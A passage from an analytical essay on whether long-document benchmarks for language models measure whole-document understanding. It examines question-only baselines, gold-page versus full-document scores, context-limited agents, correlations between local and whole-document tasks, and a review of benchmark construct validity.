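The same test separated beginners (19.6%) from advanced students (51.4%) very well. Scores evidently depended on how much German someone knew, but there was little sign that the test measured whether they connected one sentence with the next. A document benchmark could likewise rank models sensibly without measuring whole-document understanding.

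Markham's main comparison included only 84 students, so the results are compatible with order making no difference but also with a real loss of several points. Chihara (1976), in *The Cloze Procedure*, did find an effect of scrambling, and it was larger for more proficient readers. Markham found no such pattern. If Chihara is right, the same test can measure how well good readers follow connections between sentences while measuring little more than vocabulary and grammar in weak readers.

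### Forty-five seconds with the text

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Kaushik and Lipton applied this kind of test to language models, giving them only the question or only the passage from five popular benchmarks. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, models that never saw the question still got more than half of the answers right. The Children's Book Test supplies twenty sentences of a story, but models did about as well with only the last one. Models did less well on SQuAD when part of the input was missing. These models are long out of date, but the results are still evidence about the benchmarks, because if a weak model does equally well without some of the text, a reader doesn't need that text to get the same score.

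Three years later, in *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) tried to collect questions that can't be answered by reading only part of a text. They paid 22 writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching, to read articles and stories averaging about 5,000 tokens and write multiple-choice questions that require combining information from several parts.

Pang and colleagues checked the questions by testing them on readers with little time. Five people read each question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to answer. Other people answered with no time limit. Pang and colleagues counted a question as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong but the unhurried readers agreed on the answer. Of the 6,737 questions, 3,360 were hard. A separate group with no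 time limit answered 89.1% of a sample of the hard questions correctly.

The time limit is good evidence that skimming isn't enough, but weak evidence that a question needs much of the text. The answer may be in a single sentence worded so differently from the question that readers miss it in 40 seconds. Pang and colleagues also asked readers who had no time limit how much of the text each question needed. For the hard questions, 26.1% of the ratings were "at least a third" or more, compared with 21.7% for the easy ones, and 18.7% of the ratings for hard questions were "only a sentence or two". The readers agreed with each other only slightly better than chance on these ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the hard questions don't seem to need much more of the text than the easy ones.

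### Nine models under all four conditions

*VELD-QA* ran nine models under all four conditions on the same 1,452 questions, all written by people. The gold pages make up a median of 1.7% of a document's pages. Questions on tables and complex layouts come from documents averaging 102 pages, while those on charts come from single-page documents. A language model graded the answers, giving half credit for partly correct ones.

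| Model | Question only | Gold pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1% | 39.1% | 37.1% | 28.2% |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2% | 73.9% | 66.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.5% | 64.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
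| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |

Scores are low when the reader sees only the question, and for tables they are below 5%. Some of the remaining score comes from chart questions with only two possible answers. Unlike the old Gray test, this test clearly requires reading.

Every model's overall score was 2.3 to 24.4 points higher with only the gold pages, which make up about 2% of a typical document, than with all the pages. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 79.1% with all the pages is therefore evidence that it can find and read the right page in a long document, but not that it understood the other pages.

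The smaller gaps do not show that the extra pages did harm. For documents of more than eight pages, the models received the pages in batches and then combined their findings, so they never processed the whole document at once. GPT-5.4, which *VELD-QA* used in a separate comparison, scored 6.6 points lower on chart questions with "all pages" than with retrieved pages, although each of those documents has only one page. Something other than the number of pages, such as the instructions or chance, must explain that difference, and it could also explain a gap of two or three points elsewhere.

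With three retrieved pages, Claude Opus 5.5 kept 93% of what it gained from the whole document, or (74.9 − 21.4)/(79.1 − 21.4). The single-page chart documents inflate this figure, since retrieval can't omit any of their content. But in documents over 100 pages, the three best models gained only 1.6 to 3.5 points from reading everything instead of three pages, compared with 5 to 8 points in shorter documents. LURCH also reported lower scores on longer documents, especially for questions with dispersed evidence.

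Models score lower with retrieved pages than with gold pages, but the cause differs by model. When the three retrieved pages included all the gold pages, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the gold pages alone. When a gold page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower, so their gap came mainly from the search. Even with all the gold pages present, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. In 87% of these errors, the Gemini models cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. For these models, the gap mostly reflects distraction by the extra pages.

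Models sometimes answer incorrectly even when they are given the right page. The nine models averaged 28.9% on questions about tables from financial reports when given the gold pages. When GPT-5.4 also received a copy of the tables that people had typed into a spreadsheet, its score on these questions rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. A low score on a long-document benchmark can therefore come from trouble reading one table rather than from the document's length.

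These results depend on the questions. In the full benchmark, 84.6% of the questions on tables and layouts have their evidence on a single page, so it's not surprising that a few pages are enough. SimpleDoc did nearly as well as a model given the gold pages by searching more than once. It can search up to three times and read up to six pages, and it scored 77.9% using GPT-5.4. The same model scored 78.8% with the gold pages and 72.3% with all pages.

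### Agents with 16,000 tokens in view

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) took repeated searching much further and tested it on benchmarks whose questions were meant to draw on more of the text. They were interested in speed and cost, since a longer context makes text generation slower and more expensive.

The documents were stored as files, and the question went to an agent, a program in which a language model takes one action after another. The agent could search a file for a word or read a short stretch of it, normally up to about 6,000 characters. When the text in view approached 12,000 tokens, the model wrote notes on its findings and next steps, then started again with only the question and the notes. It could do this any number of times, but never had more than 16,000 tokens in view.

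Belcak and colleagues compared these agents with models that they say received the entire input. They used Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of up to about two million words. AA-LCR has 100 questions on sets of documents totaling about 100,000 tokens. LOONG has 1,600 questions on sets of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers, and its designers intended every document in a set to matter.

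| Benchmark | Model | Comparison score | Agent with at most 16,000 tokens in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% | 67.6% |
| LongBench v2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| AA-LCR | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| AA-LCR | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| LOONG (average score) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| LOONG (average score) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 82.7 |

The share of perfect answers on LOONG also rose, from 38.9% to 53.4% for Claude and from 44.4% to 51.9% for GPT. With a limit of 48,000 tokens, GPT's average score on LOONG was slightly higher still, at 84.6.

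No score fell by more than half a point, but the comparison makes it hard to say why. On LongBench v2, the comparison models probably didn't receive the whole text. GPT processed 9.1 million new tokens across 503 questions, or about 18,000 per question, far fewer than texts of this length contain. The agent processed almost the same amount, 9.6 million. Both seem to have read selectively, and only the agent had a limit on how much it could keep in view. If so, the result shows that the limit does little harm, but not how either score compares with reading the whole text.

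On AA-LCR and LOONG, the token counts match the full length of the documents, but the agents wrote much more than the models that received the full input at once. On LOONG, Claude wrote about 190 tokens per question with the full input and about 4,200 as an agent. On AA-LCR, the figures were under 500 and about 3,000. Models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, so some of Claude's 19-point gain on AA-LCR may have come from extra reasoning.

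Length limits may also have lowered Claude's score on LOONG. Claude can process at most 200,000 tokens, and the inputs average 170,000, so some were probably too long. GPT-5.6 Sol, which can process over a million, gained less. The comparison for GPT is therefore more reliable, and it still shows no loss from keeping the text in view short.

### Little reading, or many small readings?

Belcak and colleagues think their results support the intuition that "the actual amount of information required to solve those tasks remains low". If they are right, a high score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a model understands most of the text, as with *VELD-QA*.

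Several of their findings support this interpretation. For most questions, the agents' conversations didn't grow in proportion to the document. At least half of the AA-LCR questions never required either model to stop and write notes. GPT took in about 11,000 new tokens per AA-LCR question, including instructions, while the documents averaged about 94,000 tokens for that model. On LOONG it took in about 19,000 out of 170,000. On average, GPT therefore read no more than about 12% of the text on either benchmark.

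In one AA-LCR question, an agent had to rank industries, excluding broadcasting, by their breaches of consumer law over thirty years. After a few searches of documents totalling about 404,000 characters, the agent found the industries and their numbers in a 28-line passage. This is close to a local-evidence question, though Belcak and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a typical case.

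But 16,000 tokens is more than a single passage. It is about a third of the pump maker's report, or three *QuALITY* articles. The agents could also replace what they had in view many times. On one LOONG question, Claude wrote notes and started again 46 times, and on another, GPT did so 61 times.

The searches also covered more text than the agents read. When an agent searches all 120 pages for "lawsuit" and finds nothing, it learns that the word appears nowhere in the report, though it has read almost none of the text. To answer a LOONG question about which of three papers cite each other, an agent needed only a few lines, which it found by searching the full text of two papers for the name of the third. The name appeared in one reference list, and the agent then read the start of the citing paper to confirm its title.

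This supports a different interpretation, in which an agent builds up an understanding of the document from many small parts, as people do. An analyst who wants to know whether the pump maker can halve its debt looks up the loan terms, notes the repayment dates, checks them against the cash-flow statement and follows a reference to the pension deficit, without memorising all 120 pages. If an agent does the same and gets the right answer, it has combined information from across the document, which is what whole-document understanding means here. The limit of 16,000 tokens would then tell us something about how the agent reads, but very little about what the question requires.

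Each interpretation can be true of different questions in the same benchmark, and the published averages don't separate them. An experiment could do so by limiting how much an agent reads in total as well as how much it can see at once. In the pump maker's report, the research-spending question needs a 400-token table, so an agent could answer it with a total limit of 2,000 tokens. The debt question needs ten sections totaling 20,000 tokens. An agent that can see 16,000 tokens at once could answer it by taking notes, but an agent limited to reading 16,000 tokens in total could not read all ten sections.

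Researchers could limit the total text an agent may read to 2,000, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens, for example, while keeping the amount it sees at once and the length of its written reasoning the same. If LOONG scores barely changed, the questions would need little of the text. If scores fell sharply under the smaller limits, the agents would probably have been combining many parts of the text.

An agent can also use up its allowance on bad searches, which would make a simple question look demanding. To rule this out, researchers could record every passage and search result an agent saw when it answered correctly, give that record to a fresh copy of the model with no search tool, and then remove one item at a time. If the copy still answers correctly with a single passage, it is a local-evidence question, however much the agent read. If the copy fails whenever any one of several distant passages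 is missing, the question requires combining information from across the document, even though the agent never had the whole document in view.

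## Do models that answer local questions well also do well on whole-document questions?

A narrow test can substitute for a broader one if scores on the two always rise and fall together. Under that condition, a school could use a vocabulary quiz to estimate how well its pupils read novels. Benchmark makers could likewise use local questions in place of whole-document questions, and they would have good reason to, since local questions are easier to write and score.

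The average gap between local and whole-document scores doesn't show whether models that do well on local questions also do well on whole-document ones. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on local questions and 30%, 40% and 50% on whole-document questions. The average gap is 30 points, and both sets of scores rank the models in the same order. If the whole-document scores were 50%, 40% and 30% instead, the average gap would still be 30 points, but the whole-document ranking would be reversed.

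### Two abilities measured in two ways

Convergent and discriminant evidence can answer this question if researchers measure each ability in at least two ways. Suppose they test 40 models on lookup and whole-document understanding, once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers. This table gives invented correlations between each pair of tests, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

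| | Lookup, multiple choice | Lookup, written | Whole document, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, written | 0.80 | | |
| Whole document, multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.35 | |
| Whole document, written | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Scores on tests of the same ability correlate strongly even when the formats differ (0.80 and 0.75), which is convergent evidence. Scores on tests of different abilities in different formats correlate much less (0.35), which is discriminant evidence. When tests of different abilities share a format, the correlation rises to 0.45 or 0.50, so the format evidently suits some models better than others.

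With these numbers, lookup questions would be a poor substitute for whole-document questions. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in whole-document scores (0.35²). Random error in the tests lowers the correlation, and psychologists correct for this by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.35/√(0.80 × 0.75), or about 0.45, which is still low.

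If all six correlations were about 0.90, there would be no evidence of two separate abilities, and lookup scores would be a fair substitute for whole-document scores. Even then, the typical error in predicting a whole-document score would be √(1 − 0.90²), or about 0.44, times the standard deviation of those scores. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would be six or seven points, enough to rank two similar models in the wrong order.

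### LooGLE's short and long dependencies

Published comparisons are simpler than this table, and the early ones used models now long outdated. *LooGLE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave eight systems both kinds of question. GPT-3.5 wrote the 1,951 "short dependency" questions from one segment of a Wikipedia article at a time. Students wrote the 1,101 "long dependency" questions after reading whole articles and film or television scripts. Their guidelines recommended at least 5,000 words between the first and last pieces of evidence. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

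| System | Short dependency | Long dependency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, up to 32,000 tokens | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-3.5, up to 16,000 tokens | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| LlamaIndex (retrieval) | 59.6% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4, up to 8,000 tokens | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| LongLLaMA-3B | 13.8% | 6.5% |
| RWKV-4-14B | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B-32K | 3.2% | 4.2% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, and the systems rank in the same order in both, except that LlamaIndex and the smaller version of GPT-4 swap places. But most of that correlation comes from the gap between the four strong systems and the four weak ones. Among the top four, the correlation is 0.80, which could easily be due to chance with so few systems.

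The two systems that swap ranks handle long documents differently. When a document was too long for the smaller GPT-4, Li and colleagues gave it only the beginning and end. LlamaIndex could retrieve a passage from anywhere in the document, which helps when one passage is enough, but it passed on only a few passages, which probably hurts when the evidence is in many places.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the two sets of questions differ in more than their evidence. They had different writers, and well over half of the long-dependency questions are about scripts, while all the short-dependency questions are about Wikipedia. The long-dependency average also mixes very different tasks. The larger GPT-4 scored 61.3% on questions of comprehension and reasoning but 37.4% on computation, so some of its overall loss may come from arithmetic. The benchmark's successor, *LooGLE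 v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), can't help separate these causes, because all 1,934 of its questions are long-dependency. They cover law, finance, games and code, with texts of up to two million tokens.

### True and false claims about novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) kept the type of task the same while the amount of evidence varied. For its benchmark, NoCha, people who had read one of 67 novels wrote pairs of claims about the same event or character, one true and one false. Most of the novels were new, so models were unlikely to know them from training. A model received the whole book with one claim at a time and earned credit only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing gives 25%.

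For 121 pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book someone would need to read to check the claims. The table shows the combined score of six commercial models that received whole books. It also shows the score of GPT-4o, the best of the six overall, when it received only the 50 excerpts that best matched the words of the claim. Together, these excerpts averaged 17% of a book.

| Evidence needed | Pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
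|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 48 | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 58 | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The gap between sentence-level and whole-book claims is 18 points in one column and 32 in the other. This again suggests that retrieval helps most with local questions, but the columns don't isolate its effect, since one averages six models and the other covers only the strongest. With only 15 sentence-level pairs, two more mistakes would also have lowered GPT-4o's score from 73.3% to 60%.

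Karpinska and colleagues also compared NoCha with RULER, a set of artificial tasks that mostly require finding sentences planted in a long text. They conclude that such retrieval tests aren't enough to evaluate reasoning over a whole document. This is clearly right about the level of the scores, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% and Cohere's Command R 98% on the simplest planted-sentence task, but 40.2% and 19.6% on NoCha. Because both models score near the maximum on the retrieval task, it can't reveal the 20-point difference between them on NoCha.

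The full RULER scores match the NoCha ranking much better. The five models tested on both benchmarks rank in the same order on each, from Gemini 1.5 Pro (94.4% on RULER, 48.1% on NoCha) down to Phi-3-mini (43.3% and 9.3%), with a correlation of about 0.91. This agreement is weaker support for local tests than the correlation suggests. Three of the five models scored below chance on NoCha, partly because they struggled to follow the instructions, and two of those three changed places with a simpler prompt.

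The whole-book scores are also imperfect measures of understanding, because a model can evidently reach the right verdict about a novel while getting parts of the plot wrong. Three of the researchers read the explanations that models gave for correct verdicts on seven of the books. They found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

### Full and partial tasks

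*LongBench Pro* compares newer models, though the top-scoring ones are from 2025. It has 1,500 samples in English and Chinese, with texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Of its 25 task types, 14 are labelled "Full" and 11 "Partial". Many come in matching pairs, such as summarising a whole text and summarising one topic within it. All the mainstream models for which the paper reports separate Full and Partial results scored lower on Full tasks, by 7.32 to 10.84 points.

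This narrow range limits how far the rankings can differ. If d is a model's loss on Full tasks, then for any two models A and B

Full_A − Full_B = (Partial_A − Partial_B) − (d_A − d_B)

The losses differ by at most 10.84 − 7.32 = 3.52 points, so a model that leads another by more than 3.52 points on Partial tasks must also lead on Full tasks. Overall scores among the 46 models tested range from below 15 to 73.4, so for most comparisons Partial scores would be an adequate substitute for Full scores. They would be less useful for comparing the top models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro (73.4) and GPT-5 (72.6) are less than a point apart overall.

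This is the best evidence so far in favour of local questions, but it depends on whether the tasks are labelled correctly. To answer one sample question for a Full task, a reader must identify which trait of a character can't be inferred from a conversation among passengers on a coach, and that conversation seems to be enough to answer it. A sample Partial task is to list one author's articles in a certain category, ranked by popularity, and a reader might have to search the entire text to find them. If each group contains questions that belong in the other, the two scores will be closer and more strongly correlated than the abilities they are meant to measure.

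The Full group also includes counting common words and finding spelling mistakes, which take hardly any understanding. A model's Full score could therefore follow its Partial score closely even if its understanding of long arguments did not.

### Questions about a whole collection

Aggregation questions, which require a fact from every part of a text or collection, differ most from lookup questions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,316 of them in *CorpusQA*, using collections of financial, educational and property documents. A typical one asks for all the companies whose basic earnings per share are higher than diluted earnings per share. Language models extracted the relevant figures into a table, and a program then computed each answer from the table, so nobody had to read millions of words.

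Three models took the test both on collections of about 128,000 tokens and on collections of about a million.

| Model | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.8% | 37.3% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 71.0% | 11.6% |

The models rank in the same order, but the gap between first and last grows from 9 points to 39. Someone who saw only the results on the smaller collections would choose the right model but wouldn't know how much wider the gap is on the larger ones.

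Local scores can hide such differences, possibly because small error rates compound over many readings. Suppose a question depends on one figure from each of 100 reports, and a model reads each figure correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It reads all 100 correctly with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is 37% for p = 0.99 and 90% for p = 0.999. On a lookup test of 100 questions, models with these two accuracies would score about 99 and 100, and most people would call them equally good. The actual loss in accuracy would be smaller, because one misread figure doesn't always change a count or a ranking.

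How a system reads the collection matters as much as which model it uses. Lu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a retrieval system and in a "memory agent", which goes through the collection piece by piece and updates a fixed-size set of notes. On the million-token collections, the retrieval system scored 17.4% and the memory agent 45.0%, while the model scored 50.7% when given the whole collection at once. On collections of ten million tokens, which are too large for the model to take in at once, the retrieval system scored 1.2% and the memory agent 11.1%. The retrieval system's score on these larger collections is partly due to the set-up, because it fetched fewer passages than there were documents.

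### What should correlate with what?

Interpreting a correlation requires knowing what value to expect. A correlation of 0.6 between lookup and whole-document scores would be high if the two abilities were unrelated, and low if they were nearly the same. Freiesleben therefore wants researchers to set out a nomological network before they write any benchmark, listing the narrow tasks that make up an ability and stating how it should relate to other abilities. They would then build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a score for the ability, and check whether the correlations match the theory's predictions.

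Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example and takes the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted psychological account of human mental abilities. Under this theory, reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. The theory may not fit language models, but Freiesleben defends it as a starting point because people who read that a model "reasons" will assume the word means what it means for a person.

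Freiesleben argues against two rival accounts of validity, including Borsboom's causal account. Defenders of the causal account could look inside a model for the abilities that cause its scores, but Freiesleben thinks this research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviour, such as addition. They could instead stop attributing abilities to models, but they would lose a useful way of predicting what models do. Or they could treat an ability as just the behaviour. But doing well on one task doesn't cause a model to do well on another, so the account would no longer be causal.

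Under the inferential account, which Messick proposed and Michael Kane refined, validation means checking whether the evidence supports each interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben finds this account too broad and objects that it gives little help in saying what the ability is. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network, so the two accounts may be compatible.

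Borsboom replies, in a line Freiesleben quotes, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben answers that if an ability causes the scores, the expected correlations should appear, so their absence would count against the theory. When theory and scores conflict, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This advice is risky for document benchmarks, because even if lookup and whole-document scores correlated at 0.95, someone who believed in two separate abilities could always say that the whole-document questions were too local. The coach conversation in *LongBench Pro* shows that this complaint can be fair, but using it to dismiss every contrary result would leave the theory untested.

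A modest nomological network for documents might include the claim that a reader must be able to find passages in order to combine them. Models that are bad at lookup should then also be bad at whole-document questions, while models that are good at lookup could be good or bad at them. A plot of the two scores would show a triangle of points rather than a line. A single correlation would hide this pattern and depend heavily on how many weak models the researchers included, as it does in *LooGLE*.

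### Taking model size into account

Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on any two tests tend to correlate whether or not they draw on the same ability. Suppose local and whole-document scores correlate at 0.90, and each also correlates at 0.90 with the size of the model. The correlation that remains once size is held constant is

(0.90 − 0.90 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.90²) ≈ 0.47

Among models of the same size, in other words, a local score would be a much weaker guide.

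Ryan Kearns built this idea into a statistical model in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. Psychologists often explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities, called latent factors. Researchers who study scaling laws predict scores from the size of a language model. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two:

f = w log n + u

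x = L f + e

The number of parameters in a language model, a common measure of its size, is n, and f is the list of its hidden abilities. The weights w give the effect of size on each ability, and u is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. The scores x depend on the abilities through the weights L, plus errors e specific to each test. Kearns first transforms the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship, because even the worst model gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing and no model can exceed 100%.

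Kearns fitted this structured model to the scores of 4,395 language models from a public leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for model size. In an ordinary factor model, with no transformation and no size term, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. In the structured model, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant "general ability" in such studies is mostly a proxy for size.

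Another of Kearns's results casts doubt on that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped transformation but no size term divided the variation almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant ability, not the information about size. Including size did improve two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. For the strongest fifth of models on each task, the average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that ignores errors specific to each test and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

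None of the 19 tasks involves a long document, so these results don't show how lookup relates to whole-document understanding. The same method could show this if someone collected both kinds of score for enough models. It would test whether whole-document tests share an ability that lookup tests don't, after accounting for model size. Two obstacles are that companies often don't publish the size of their best models, and that many models on public leaderboards are near-copies of each other. In an earlier study of the same leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-copies.

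Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of general strength. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how well their developers trained them, and better training may raise every score. The 0.48 that remains in Kearns's data could therefore reflect general quality rather than an ability that particular tasks share.

### When the correlation breaks

Someone who only wants to rank existing models may not care why the two scores move together. If general strength drives both, a local test still ranks the models correctly. The reason matters when a developer finds a way to raise one score without raising the other.

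Retrieval already weakens the link between local and whole-document performance to some extent. It moved LlamaIndex ahead of a GPT-4 model on *LooGLE*'s local questions but not on its long-dependency ones, and it made Gemini 2.5 Pro much worse at aggregation. Training could have a similar effect. The training sets examined in *LongForge* use a smaller share of the text as documents get longer, so training on them might mainly improve lookup. Agents that search a document repeatedly and take notes could have the opposite effect, by getting better at combining passages when their lookup scores are already near the maximum.

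A correlation among ordinary language models is therefore weak evidence about a system that reads differently. Suppose a bank is choosing between two ordinary models and a retrieval system to assess the pump maker's debt plan. If one of the models is far better at lookup, *LongBench Pro* gives the bank reason to expect that it will also be better at the debt question. But the retrieval system could find the research budget as reliably as either model and still miss the pension deficit. To know whether lookup scores are a fair guide to all three, someone would have to test retrieval systems on whole-document questions too, which the lookup scores were supposed to make unnecessary.

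## How well do benchmark authors support their claims, and what would support look like here?

Benchmark authors could run such tests themselves and report the results with their scores. About half of recent benchmark papers offer some evidence that their scores measure the intended ability, but that evidence can be as little as a suggestion that the design captures what users want.

Researchers were already criticizing benchmarks for weak evidence in 2021. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that a much higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task, but they knew of no simple test for whether a benchmark meets this standard. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compared benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a *Sesame Street*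 book that claims to show everything in the world but has arbitrary categories, such as a Carrot Room. They objected that tasks were often chosen because they were easy to collect, though they did not deny that such benchmarks are useful.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues measured how common these problems are. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for the language conferences). Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" in their titles and abstracts. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out papers that didn't seem to be mainly about a new benchmark, or whose benchmark needed audio or video, which left 522. A team of 29 experts read those, kept 445, and filled in a codebook for each, a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon,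 the task, the metric and the claim.

| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| At least some items come from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| The paper compares results with those on similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
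| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites these results and concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading because they lack construct validity or evidence for it. That goes too far, because a benchmark's scores may measure the right thing even if its paper offers no evidence of validity, though readers then have less reason to rely on them.

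Claims can easily fit a loose definition, which weakens a result that seems to contradict the critics. The reviewers judged the authors' claims consistent with the scope of their own definitions in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. For example, if a paper defines long-document understanding as answering questions about long documents, a hundred questions like A, on the pump maker's research spending, fit the definition. The problem is then the definition, because readers who take "understanding" in its ordinary sense will draw a conclusion that the authors never defended.

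### How often the reviewers agreed

The review leaves out computer-vision conferences, benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and everything published after 2024, including many newer document benchmarks. The automatic screening also missed some relevant papers. In a check on 50 papers, it kept eight of the nine that people would have kept.

A more serious limitation is how often reviewers disagreed. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a version of kappa:

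κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of papers on which the reviewers agreed and k is the number of possible answers. Kappa averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, which is moderate, but it was much lower for some of the main results. Reviewers agreed only 53.66% of the time on whether a paper defines its phenomenon, a yes-or-no question, so κ = (0.5366 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.07. Two people who each said yes to a random 78.2% of the papers would agree more often, about 66% of the time. Kappa was 0.317 for whether a definition is contested and 0.305 for whether a paper assesses its benchmark's validity.

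Kappa is much higher for whether claims match the definition, at 0.854, but this is little evidence that the reviewers could tell the 18 exceptions apart from the rest. This version of kappa assumes that a random guesser picks each answer equally often, and nearly every answer here was yes. Two people who said yes at random to 96% of the papers would agree about 92% of the time, and the reviewers agreed 93% of the time.

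The review also gives inconsistent figures for contested definitions. The main text puts the share at 47.8%, but the appendix lists 225 contested and 203 widely agreed definitions, which would make 52.6% contested. The review is good evidence that weak definitions and missing evidence are common, but its percentages are rough.

### The recommendations applied to documents

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations based on the review. Bean says in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that one of the academics who reviewed their work saw these as largely "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". The most relevant for document benchmarks are to define the phenomenon, choose representative items and acknowledge the limits of reused datasets.

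Document benchmarks need a clear definition of "long-document understanding" because the term could mean coping with a long input, finding things in it or combining them. Bean and colleagues want a definition precise enough to build a test from, a note of what it leaves out, and separate measurements of any component abilities. They suggest stating what a term does not include when researchers disagree about it. A benchmark author could write, for example, "Finding a figure stated in one table is not whole-document understanding." Readers could then classify question A before seeing any scores.

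The items should also represent the questions that the claim is about. At least 27.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is easily available. Bean and colleagues prefer random sampling, or stratified sampling, which draws a set number of items from each group. Suppose a benchmark maker has a log of 5,000 questions that analysts asked about annual reports, of which 80% are like A, 15% like B (whether profit rose without one-off gains) and 5% like C (whether the debt plan is realistic). A random sample of 200 would include only about ten like C, and with ten questions, chance alone could move a score of 50% by about 31 points either way. If the maker draws 70 of each kind instead, the margin falls to about 12 points. The maker can still estimate how well a model would do on the analysts' own mix:

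overall score = 0.80a + 0.15b + 0.05c

where a, b and c are the scores on the three kinds of question.

Without such a log, it is harder to know whether a benchmark covers a particular use. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds items matching a described use in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. If a bank described questions like C and the tool found only lookups, the bank would have a reason to write its own test.

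Authors who reuse an older dataset should report its strengths and limits, explain their changes, and compare scores on the old and new versions. For MP-DocVQA, the main limits are that every answer is still on one page and that some questions no longer identify a single table. The natural way to compare the versions is to score a model with the original page and then with all the pages, which is also one of the partial-document tests.

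The other five recommendations also have direct uses here.

| Recommendation | What document benchmark authors could do |
|---|---|
| Measure only the phenomenon | Supply the gold page separately, to see how many errors come from misreading a table |
| Prepare for contamination | Ask the questions without the document, and keep some hidden questions about newly published reports |
| Use statistics to compare models | Give a confidence interval for each kind of question |
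| Analyse errors | Sort wrong answers into wrong page, wrong figure, failure to combine evidence, and unclear question |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why these questions require the ability named in the title |

### From answers to a decision

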